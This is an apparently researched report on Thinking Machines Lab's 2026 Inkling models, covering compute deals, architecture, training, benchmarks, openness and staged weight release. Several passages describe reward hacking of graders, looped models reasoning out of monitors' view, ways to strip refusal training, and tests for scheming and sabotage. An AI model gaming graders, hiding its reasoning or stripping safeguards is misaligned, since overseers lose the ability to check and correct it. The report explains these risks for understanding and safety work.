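Since January 2026 Thinking Machines has released four language models, all in its Inkling family, and previewed a system for live conversation. It trained at least the first two models on Nvidia's GB300 machines. In March it agreed to take one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation machines, which it doesn't plan to start using until early 2027.

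### The Nvidia agreement

Murati made her largest known computing deal less than two months after Chintala became CTO. On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to train its models and run its services. The two companies also planned to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also made a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines. It had already invested in 2025 and did not disclose the new terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026).

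A gigawatt measures how much electricity the machines use, not how fast they calculate. Bloomberg compares it to the power used by about 750,000 homes. The announcement doesn't give the number of processors. If each one needs 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment, a gigawatt (a million kilowatts) would run roughly 400,000 to 500,000 processors.

The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the computing commitment at tens of billions of dollars. That is many times the $2 billion Murati raised in 2025, so she will need much more money. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that in September she was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Nvidia would supply about half. These figures come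 from Andreessen Horowitz's description of the talks to its own investors, not from Thinking Machines.

Even that round would pay for only part of the gigawatt. Nvidia would also be funding a customer that could spend the money on Nvidia's chips, so the high valuation is weaker evidence of confidence in the company than if all the money came from investors with nothing to sell it.

### The computers it already uses

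If Nvidia keeps to the schedule, none of the models released in 2026 can have been trained on the new machines. For now, Thinking Machines rents at least some of its computers. On 22 April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply the company with more computing, including Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems. Each is a cabinet of 72 GPUs joined by the fast links that Chintala had praised in the Latent Space interview.

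In early tests, the new machines trained and ran models twice as fast as the previous generation. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that a source told TechCrunch the contract was worth "single-digit billions" of dollars. Thinking Machines had been using Google's cloud since 2025, before Chintala became CTO.

Google Cloud also highlights its network, which matters for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, some GPUs generate attempts at a task while others use the results to update the model's weights. The new weights must then be copied to the first group. For a model with 975 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that means repeatedly copying almost 2 terabytes.

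Thinking Machines also uses Google's software to store data, manage large groups of machines and repair some faults automatically. Myle Ott, a founding researcher at the company, said this let the team concentrate on Tinker and reinforcement learning. The company gives infrastructure a high priority but buys some of the lower layers instead of building them itself.

Thinking Machines Lab signed a smaller contract in September with Crusoe, another cloud company, for $65 million a year. ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026) reports that Crusoe will run finished models for the lab, including Inkling and two Chinese GLM models. The contract covers serving customers, not training.

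### Interaction models

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines previewed what it calls interaction models, which let people work with an AI system through speech and vision in real time. These models seem to be the closest thing the company has shown to the consumer voice assistant that Murati had planned for 2026.

A model that reasons for a minute before each reply is too slow for conversation, so the system uses a separate model to reason in the background. If a user asks a difficult question about a chart, for example, the interaction model could keep talking with the user while the background model works out the answer. Thinking Machines Lab says that filling this background role was a major goal of Inkling's design.

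This helps explain why Inkling accepts sound and images as well as text. Many models first process images or sound with a large separate network called an encoder, but Inkling does much less preparation. It cuts an image into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, so a 400 by 400 image becomes 100 squares, and a small network turns each square into a list of numbers like the one Inkling uses for a word.

Inkling divides sound into pieces a tenth of a second long, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). For each piece, it records how strong the sound is at different pitches, rounded to a fixed set of levels. The same layers then process words, images and sounds together.

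Inkling scored 91.4% on VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88.8% for Alibaba's open Qwen3-Omni. On a second audio test, Audio MC, it scored 56.6%, compared with 66.8% for Gemini and 24.3% for Qwen3-Omni. These are good results for an open model, but the tests don't measure how natural a live conversation feels. Inkling produces only text, so another part of the system has to generate the speech.

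### How Inkling uses a small part of its weights

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token.

Each of its 66 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In all but the first two layers, Inkling divides the feed-forward part into 258 smaller networks called experts. When a token reaches one of these layers:

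1. A small network called the router gives each expert a score for that token.
2. The software chooses the six experts with the highest scores out of 256.
3. It runs those six, plus two shared experts that process every token.
4. It adds up the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together, dividing the work in whatever way reduces the error. The experts therefore don't necessarily specialise in subjects a person would recognise, such as law or chemistry.

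Inkling runs about 3% of its experts for each token. It always runs the attention parts and the first two layers in full, so it uses a slightly larger share of its total parameters, 4.2%. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, compares this with two Chinese models: GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion of about a trillion. Inkling is much larger than GLM-5.2 but does about as much arithmetic per token.

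This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of GPU memory, which takes eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. A compressed version, which stores most weights in 4 bits instead of 16, needs 600 gigabytes, or four of those GPUs.

The router may send most tokens to a few experts, in which case the others learn little and the GPUs that hold them sit idle. Thinking Machines largely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, which deals with this by adjusting the experts' scores. Suppose one expert scores 0.60 and another 0.58, and only one can be chosen. If the first has been getting too many tokens, the software subtracts, say, 0.05 from its score when choosing, and the second gets the token.

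### Attention, word order and short convolutions

Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts, because each token may need to be compared with every earlier one. In 55 of its 66 layers, Inkling compares a token only with the nearest 512. The other 11 layers cover the whole text. A new token at the end of a million-token text therefore needs about 11 million comparisons instead of 66 million.

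Attention also needs a way to represent word order, or it could easily confuse "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's list of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. The result of comparing two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are.

Inkling instead learns a correction for distance. When it compares a token with one three places earlier, it adds the correction for a distance of three to a score for how well the tokens' contents match. The correction also depends on the token itself, so Inkling can weight distances differently for different words.

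Raschka found in the released files that the correction applies only to distances of up to 1,024 tokens, even in the layers that cover the whole text. Inkling can still use tokens further back, but it weighs them only by how well their content matches. Thinking Machines says this method works better than RoPE and handles long texts better. The limit may be part of the reason, because even in a very long text the model never needs a correction for a distance it didn't learn in training.

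Inkling's other unusual feature is its short convolutions, which mix a token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. Suppose one of these numbers is 8 for the current token and 6, 4 and 2 for the previous three, nearest first, and the model has learned the weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The new number is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.6. Inkling does this at four points in every layer. Hugging Face suggests that the convolutions handle relationships between neighbouring words, so attention and the experts can be used for other things.

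That explanation is plausible, but Raschka points out that the company didn't publish an experiment that removes only the convolutions. He would like to see the same test for the distance correction. Without these tests, it is hard to tell how much either feature contributes to Inkling's performance.

### Pre-training

Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company called this its first major training effort. If Alex Heath was right that it was not training its own foundation model before January, it did most of the work on Inkling in about six months.

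A standard rule gives a rough figure for the amount of arithmetic. Training uses each active weight about three times per token, as in John Schulman's calculation for LoRA. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, which makes six operations. The total is

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model that used all 975 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 24 times as much computation. The estimate leaves out some of the computation for attention and all of the later training, so the true total is higher.

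If a GPU does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for a GB300, pre-training takes about 128,000 GPU-days, or 32 days on 4,000 GPUs. A gigawatt would power 400,000 of these GPUs, which could in principle finish in about eight hours. In practice, a cluster that large would lose a lot of time to communication, though Vera Rubin chips should be faster. Even so, Murati ordered far more computing than another Inkling would need.

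The company trained most of its first model's weights with the Muon optimizer and the rest with Adam, which is more common. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, while Muon keeps one and calculates the change to a whole matrix at once. The plan for changing the step size and other settings during training drew on the company's work on modular manifolds, which Jeremy Bernstein described in a 2025 blog post before Chintala arrived.

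The software also shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step to stop them from growing too large. Thinking Machines made this shrinkage proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step size cuts the shrinkage to a quarter. It found this kept the overall size of the weights stable however long training lasted.

### Reinforcement learning and adjustable effort

After pre-training, the company briefly fine-tuned Inkling on answers from other open models. It then used most of its post-training computing for reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks in mathematics, programming and other fields.

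This training was asynchronous, so the GPUs generating attempts didn't wait for the others to finish updating the weights. This wastes less time, but some attempts come from slightly outdated weights. In a 2025 experiment, Horace He had shown that a much smaller mismatch, caused by rounding alone, could make training collapse. Thinking Machines reports that two long runs stayed stable.

Inkling's scores on reasoning tests improved "log-linearly", meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts, such as from 300,000 to 3 million or from 3 million to 30 million, raised the score by about the same amount. The scores showed no sign of reaching a ceiling.

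The same training taught Inkling to adjust how long it thinks. A message at the start of each task set an effort level, and the software subtracted a small penalty for every token, with a larger penalty at lower effort. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, and that Inkling is right 70% of the time if it writes 1,000 tokens and 95% of the time if it writes 6,000. At low effort, with a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the short attempt earns 0.60 on average and the long one 0.35. At high effort, with a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, they earn 0.69 and 0.89. Inkling therefore learns to write briefly at low effort and at length at high effort.

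On Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, Inkling matched Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra using a third as many tokens. Raschka calls this useful but notes that which model is faster in practice also depends on the hardware and software. As a side effect of the penalty, Inkling's written reasoning gradually lost its grammatical filler, though people could still follow it.

The company used two automated graders for long answers. The first compared each answer with a list of points it should contain. Used alone, this grader rewards a model for including every claim that might be on the list, true or not. The second grader therefore searched the web to check each claim and penalised those that failed.

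Thinking Machines trained Inkling to forecast using real questions with known outcomes and a scoring rule under which a model does best by stating its actual level of confidence. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between it and the outcome. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% gets 0.30.

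This seems to have worked well for forecasting. An earlier version of Inkling scored 61.1 on ForecastBench without web search, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 59.1 and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 61.7. It worked less well for factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, found that Inkling got 40% of them right on one test and had a hallucination rate of 63%, meaning that when it didn't know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of saying so.

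### How good Inkling was

Thinking Machines said at the launch that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended the model for fine-tuning because of its efficiency and range of inputs. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

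The company's own results support its modest description:

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | 26.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 77.6% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 56.4% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
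| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 32.4% | 38.7% | 38.1% | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

The last two columns are closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the others are open-weights models. Inkling beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, its main American rival among open models, on four of the five tests. The Chinese models beat Inkling at hard reasoning and programming, in some cases by a wide margin. Inkling beat both closed models only at following instructions.

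Raschka warns against reading much into small gaps. Some of the rivals' figures came from outside reports, and Thinking Machines ran Inkling's Terminal-Bench test with its own software. But GLM 5.2 led that test by 19 points, too large a gap for differences in testing to explain.

The company also claimed that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of the open models it compared on FORTRESS, which tests whether a model refuses requests related to weapons and violence. Inkling scored 78.0%, barely above Nemotron's 77.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% but did much worse than Inkling on harmless requests that looked dangerous, scoring 55.1% to Inkling's 95.9%.

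### Inkling-Small

On 30 July, the company released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. It trained this model on GB300 systems too, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

Inkling-Small was nearly as good as Inkling with less than a third of the parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave Inkling-Small 40 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, compared with 41 for Inkling. The smaller model did slightly better on some reasoning tests. It scored 32% on Humanity's Last Exam to Inkling's 30%, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. It also wrote 24,000 tokens per task on average, about half as many as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

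Thinking Machines attributes this to better pre-training data and methods. Its engineers evidently learned a lot from their first large model, or at least found improvements too late to use in it.

In the company's tests, however, a preview version of the smaller model answered only 20.9% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for Inkling. Its score on Terminal-Bench was 11 points lower. A model with fewer weights has less room to store facts, so better training can make up for small size more easily in reasoning than in knowledge.

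### Inkling 2 Small and the change of scale

The second generation began on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small. It has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, and uses 17 billion of them per token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 on the Intelligence Index and says this "far surpasses" the company's earlier models. Inkling's score of 41 in July isn't comparable, because the index's tests have since become much harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the new model scored 18 points more than Inkling-Small on version 5.0.1 of the index. That puts Inkling-Small at about 13 on the new version, compared with 40 in July.

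Individual tests, which compare the two models directly, also show a large improvement:

| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office automation and similar work by agents) | 5% | 46% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 5% | 25% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 12% | 29% |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 34% | 56% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1: accuracy on factual questions | 32% | 34% |
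| AA-Omniscience v1.1: hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |

Inkling 2 Small had only slightly more factual knowledge than Inkling-Small. Its hallucination rate fell mainly because it answered fewer of the questions, 53% compared with 77% for Inkling-Small. This is still an improvement, because a wrong answer is usually worse for the user than no answer.

Thinking Machines credits more efficient pre-training and a single large reinforcement learning run, which included hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. In many of these, an AI grader checked the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests. This should reduce the reward for tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem. The company also let programmers try early versions under the name Fledge-Alpha.

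The new model is better partly because it reasons for longer, averaging about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, roughly four times as many as Inkling-Small. Each token also uses 17 billion parameters instead of 12 billion, so a task takes about 5.7 times as much arithmetic. This fits Artificial Analysis's finding that the model costs almost six times as much to run.

It scored 72.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Of the other open models compared, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher, at 77.0%, while Kimi K3 scored 68.5%, GLM-5.3-Flash 63.4% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 60.0%.

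Another of the company's tests is closer to Chintala's field. Models have ten hours to solve 69 problems by writing fast kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 about 60 each, and Mistral Large 4 about 50. PyTorch's developers had to write and tune hundreds of kernels, so a model that does most of this work could be useful to the company's engineers.

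### How Inkling 2 Mini reuses its layers

On 20 November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. It is a looped transformer. Transformers, the standard design for language models, normally pass each token through a series of layers once, but a looped transformer repeats some of those layers several times.

*Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model as having 24 layers in four blocks of six. A token goes through the first block once, the two middle blocks three times and the last block once, which gives 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layers' worth of processing with the weights of 24.

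Repeating the same calculation is useful because each pass starts from the result of the previous one. For example, to find the square root of 2, you can guess a number, divide 2 by it, average the result with your guess, and repeat with the average as the new guess. Starting from 1, the first pass gives 1.5, the second about 1.417 and the third about 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. A looped model's layers learn what to do on each pass, and they may not refine an answer this neatly.

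Looping saves memory, which usually limits a model on a laptop, but it doesn't save arithmetic. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the model uses 3.1 billion different weights for each token of text, or 5.4 billion counting repeated weights each time they're used.

Thinking Machines tested the value of the loops by training a version without them. That version took 7.5% less computing to train, but needed 2.4 times as much at run time to do equally well. Looping seems worthwhile if these results hold for larger models, because a company trains a model once and its customers may run it billions of times.

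The engineers also saved memory by removing two-thirds of the model's experts partway through training. They then trained what was left on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. To save more memory, they trained most of the weights in a 4-bit format, so users don't lose quality by compressing them afterwards. The finished model takes up about 20 gigabytes. To demonstrate it, the company's researchers had it build a playable flight simulator on a MacBook Pro during a flight, without an internet connection.

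Thinking Machines points out that a looped model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This is a drawback because developers often read a model's written reasoning to check for mistakes or deception. The problem is probably limited for Inkling 2 Mini, because it still writes about 152,000 tokens per task, more than the similarly capable Qwen3.8 27B. It would become more serious if developers used many more loops and much less text.

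### Where the models stand in December 2026

These are the Intelligence Index scores of all four models, with the two scales kept apart:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | July scale | November scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | 41 | – |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | – | 31 |
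| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26 billion | 5.4 billion, counting loops | – | 20 |

The laptop model scores 7 points higher than Inkling-Small, assuming Artificial Analysis didn't change the scale again between 5 and 20 November. It probably also beats the original Inkling, because the two July models had almost the same score. It generates about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small, but the improvement is still very fast for four months.

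Inkling 2 Small scores the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models, at its high setting. It scored 25% on FrontierCode, compared with 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium setting, but only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with Sonnet's 30%. Based on early November rankings, it would be the best open-weights model from outside China once the company released its weights. It is far behind the best closed models. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which clearly beat it at writing kernels. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took second place on the index later in November.

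Inkling 2 Mini is strong for its size. It matches Qwen3.8 27B on the index but costs $0.59 per task instead of $3.53 and takes 9 minutes instead of 38. OpenAI's small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, scores 28 and costs $0.15 per task, so it is a better choice for customers who just want good answers at a low price. Inkling 2 Mini makes more sense for people who want to fine-tune a model, keep their data on their own computers or work offline.

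The company is presumably working on a stronger model. Axios reported in July that the company was training more powerful successors to Inkling, and the company used a larger internal model to train Inkling 2 Mini. The name "Inkling 2 Small" also suggests that a full-size Inkling 2 will follow. If the Vera Rubin machines arrive on time, the company will be able to train on a much larger scale in 2027.

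## How open are the company's models?

Anyone can download most of Thinking Machines' models, change them and sell the result. But nobody outside the company can rebuild them, because it keeps the training data and code private. It gives the weights away once it is satisfied with its safety tests, and charges customers to fine-tune and run the models on Tinker.

### What the company releases

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists the same licence for the smaller model. People may use an Apache-licensed model commercially and keep their changes private. If they pass it on, they have to include the licence and mark the files they changed.

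NVIDIA offers Inkling on its site, where it also links to an acceptable use policy from Thinking Machines (NVIDIA, 2026). The Apache licence doesn't restrict what people use a model for, so it is unclear whether this policy binds someone who only downloads the weights.

The company worked with outside developers to make Inkling run on free programs such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It also added three audio recipes to the Tinker Cookbook.

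Alongside Inkling 2 Mini, Thinking Machines Lab released a research version that can repeat its middle layers a varying number of times. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes using this version to study how much a looped model can reason without writing anything down. With one pass through the loop, the model could do tasks that take a person about 16 seconds, which rose to 37 seconds with three passes. Its written reasoning got shorter with more loops but stayed readable. The release lets other researchers check these results.

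The company has not released its training data, its pre-training code, or any intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers use these checkpoints to find out when a model developed a skill or an unwanted behavior. The two versions of Inkling on Hugging Face are the same finished model at different levels of compression. A few research groups publish their training data, code, and checkpoints, though usually for much smaller models.

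### What it discloses about its data

Simon Willison liked Inkling's licence but not its documentation. He wrote that the model card, in which a developer describes a model and its risks, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. It linked to an even shorter document on training data, "with almost nothing of interest in it".

Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* lists public web content, data from third parties and synthetic data, meaning data made by AI models. It says some of the content may be under copyright. But it also says that it describes the company's general practices and not any particular model, so readers learn almost nothing about Inkling.

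The company published a more informative document, which Willison didn't mention, on a European Union form. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), Inkling trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The company licensed some of the text and images from rights holders, got other private datasets from third parties, and collected web pages with crawlers. It didn't train Inkling on anything users typed into its products.

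Even in this form, the only dataset the company named was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. When asked for the most important websites crawled, it listed types of content, such as academic and code-related material. It named no outside models when asked which ones had produced synthetic data, although it named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post on the same day.

An outsider therefore can't check whether Inkling trained on a particular book, or whether questions from a benchmark got into its training data.

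### Comparison with an open-source project

PyTorch is a useful comparison, because outsiders can change the official version as well as their own copies:

| What an outsider might want to do | PyTorch | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in a product for free | Yes | Yes |
| Change a private copy | Yes, by editing the code | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Find out why it does something | Read the code | Experiment on the weights, without the data |
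| Build it again from the beginning | Yes | No |
| Study its history | Yes, change by change | No, only finished models |
| Get a fix into the official version | Yes, if maintainers accept it | Only if the company retrains the model |
| Gain a say in its direction | Yes, by becoming a maintainer | No |

Businesses can use and adapt Inkling about as freely as PyTorch, but outside contributors have much less freedom to improve it for everyone. For example, a hospital that finds that Inkling confuses two drugs can fine-tune its own copy and publish the result. But fine-tuned weights are hard to merge into the official model, so to fix that model, the hospital would have to send the company its examples and hope the company trains on them.

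### What "trained from scratch" means

Thinking Machines Lab says it trained Inkling "from scratch". It also relied on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 for part of the design and Kimi K2.5 for some of the training data.

AI developers often reuse published designs, and Thinking Machines took most of the design of Inkling's experts from DeepSeek-V3. The company still had to train all 975 billion of Inkling's weights, because a design doesn't include them. Raschka considers several of Inkling's other features unusual.

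Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 generated some of the examples on which Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling before reinforcement learning. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used this data in the "final training phase", which is a little misleading because most of the post-training came afterwards.

A first stage like this is useful because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, 32 attempts will almost always produce nothing to learn from. If imitation first raises its success rate to one in ten, 32 attempts will produce about three correct answers.

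The news article *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling to Challenge Chinese Open Source Dominance* calls this distillation and describes it as controversial. Distillation is most controversial when a developer copies a closed model against its owner's terms. That objection is much weaker here because Moonshot had released Kimi's weights for others to use.

"Trained from scratch" is therefore accurate in the usual sense that the developer didn't start from another model's weights. Microsoft AI (2026) set a stricter standard for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, which it pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens without synthetic data from language models. It also tried to remove AI-written text from the material it collected. Thinking Machines doesn't claim to have met this standard. It reports using both its own and other companies' models to make synthetic data, but doesn't say how much of that data went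 into pre-training.

The imitation stage took little computing, but even a fairly small set of examples can give a model habits that later training builds on. One worry is that Inkling could have learned from Kimi to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer questions about these subjects directly. The company says that Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, tested Inkling for propaganda and censorship and found that it strongly tended not to comply with censorship.

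### The argument for customisable models

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 statement, is Thinking Machines Lab's fullest case for letting customers change its models. It starts with economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among many people. For example, a shopkeeper knows which products to put by the door but may not be able to explain why, and the best choice may be different next month. The company thinks one central AI would have the same trouble collecting this knowledge as a central planner. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no important information is hidden.

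It concludes that people should adapt AI where they work, by changing the weights as well as the prompt. It argues that a prompt changes a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. If prompts could change those habits, the model would be unsafe, because anyone could attack it with a prompt.

The company also makes a political argument. If a few laboratories decide what values AI has, other people will try to take control of those laboratories. And if AI does most valuable work without human help, governments and companies will have less reason to care about what ordinary people want. Thinking Machines would prefer many AI systems that disagree and compete.

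Hayek's idea supports giving AI local knowledge, but it doesn't show that this knowledge belongs in the weights. A central model can read a shop's current prices in a document or look them up, which is much easier than retraining the model whenever prices change. In Kevin Lu's experiment at Thinking Machines, the fine-tuned model still got most questions about the company's documents wrong, which suggests that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to teach facts. It seems better suited to judgement and style, which are easier to show in examples than to write down.

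At Inkling's launch, the company demonstrated this by asking the model to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote a training program, ran it on Tinker and tested the result in about 27 minutes. Its scoring rule gave 10 points to any answer without an "e" and none to any other. That rule is easy to check, though it would also give full marks to nonsense, and a shopkeeper's judgement would be much harder to score.

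The company also criticises other laboratories for training each flagship model on output from the previous one, because each model then inherits its predecessor's traits. The criticism also applies to the company's own models, since it trained Inkling partly on text from Kimi, and Inkling 2 Mini on text from a larger Inkling model.

Finally, the argument supports Tinker more strongly than it supports open weights, because customers can fine-tune a model on Tinker even when the company keeps the original weights private. Open weights matter more for the company's claim that organisations should own their AI instead of renting it, since an owner can keep using a model after its developer raises the price or closes the service.

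### How free weights could make money

Thinking Machines gives away the weights in the hope that people who try a model will pay to customise it. Inkling is free, but it needs many expensive GPUs, and many customers would rather pay for Tinker than manage their own. The company also says its incentives match its customers' because it gains when they stay different, unlike a laboratory that sells everyone the same model and gains by absorbing what each customer knows.

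Training its own models also makes the company less dependent on the other developers who supplied every model on Tinker in January 2026. If they had stopped releasing weights, Tinker would have had few new models to offer.

TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Tinker's prices for that model. Training costs $1.50 per million tokens with a context of up to 64,000 tokens, and $3.00 with up to 256,000. Reading a prompt costs $0.30 per million tokens and writing an answer costs $1.00. Training three times on 10 million tokens of examples would cost $45 at the lower rate.

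Reinforcement learning brings in more revenue. A job with 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt uses 640 million tokens. A customer would pay $640 to generate them and $960 to train on them, or $1,600 in total. The company would need to sell about 40,000 such jobs a year just to cover its $65 million annual contract with Crusoe.

Long programming tasks could change this estimate a lot. If each attempt took 150,000 tokens at the long-context price, the same job would cost $192,000, and about 340 such jobs would cover the contract. The company's income therefore probably depends more on a few customers with demanding tasks than on thousands of small experiments. Neither estimate includes salaries, the cost of training new models or the much larger commitment to Nvidia's machines.

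Other companies can also sell the same models. Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten offered Inkling at launch, and the Apache licence lets any of them sell fine-tuning too. A customer can train on Tinker, download the result and pay somebody else to run it, possibly for years.

An analyst at the research firm The Futurum Group, quoted in *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling*, argues that a company's fine-tuned model becomes part of its software, so switching gets more expensive with each customisation. This should help keep customers on Inkling, but not necessarily on Tinker. Progress in AI could also weaken the effect. The laptop-sized Inkling 2 Mini beat Inkling-Small less than four months after Inkling-Small's release, so a customer who had fine-tuned the older model might have done better to start again.

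Some evidence suggests that people want what the company offers. The hedge fund Bridgewater pays for Tinker, and five hosting companies supported Inkling from the first day. Ollama offers models for people to run on their own computers, and its page *inkling-2-mini* showed 7,281 downloads about a day after that model's release. But these downloads show interest in the model more than in the paid service, because they are free and people who run a model on a laptop may never need Tinker.

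### Why the company releases weights in stages

Thinking Machines can't take back the weights it has published. Someone has already uploaded an unofficial copy of the company's first model to Hugging Face under the title *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*. If Thinking Machines deleted its own copy, people could still download that one, and the licence allows them to share it.

Safety training doesn't solve this problem, because people can remove it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, cites research showing that this training is shallow. One group found that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in the numbers inside a model, and that removing this pattern makes the model stop refusing. Another found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model made to start with "Sure, here is how" will often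 carry on.

The company therefore proposes to widen access gradually:

1. Trusted organisations that defend computer systems query the model first, so that they can find weaknesses and fix them. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build protective tools, such as programs that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers study the model's internal workings and what it does without its safeguards.
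4. The public uses the model through a service that the company monitors.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

A model doesn't have to go through every stage, and it may never reach the last one. Thinking Machines says it will choose the most open option the evidence supports at each point. It counts Tinker as a step between answering queries and releasing weights, because the company can monitor customers and cut off anyone who misuses a model.

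The company also hopes to make some models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. Even a model that reasons well may be unable to work out a laboratory procedure that is missing from its training data. Removing the material would be a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse, but the company accepts that a capable enough model might rediscover what was removed.

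### What it tested before releasing Inkling

Thinking Machines asked whether releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small would add much risk beyond that of existing open models. Its own tests covered weapons and hacking, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages through text, images and sound. It also tested harmless requests that looked similar, to check that the models weren't refusing everything.

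Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for signs that it might scheme, sabotage work or notice that it was being tested.

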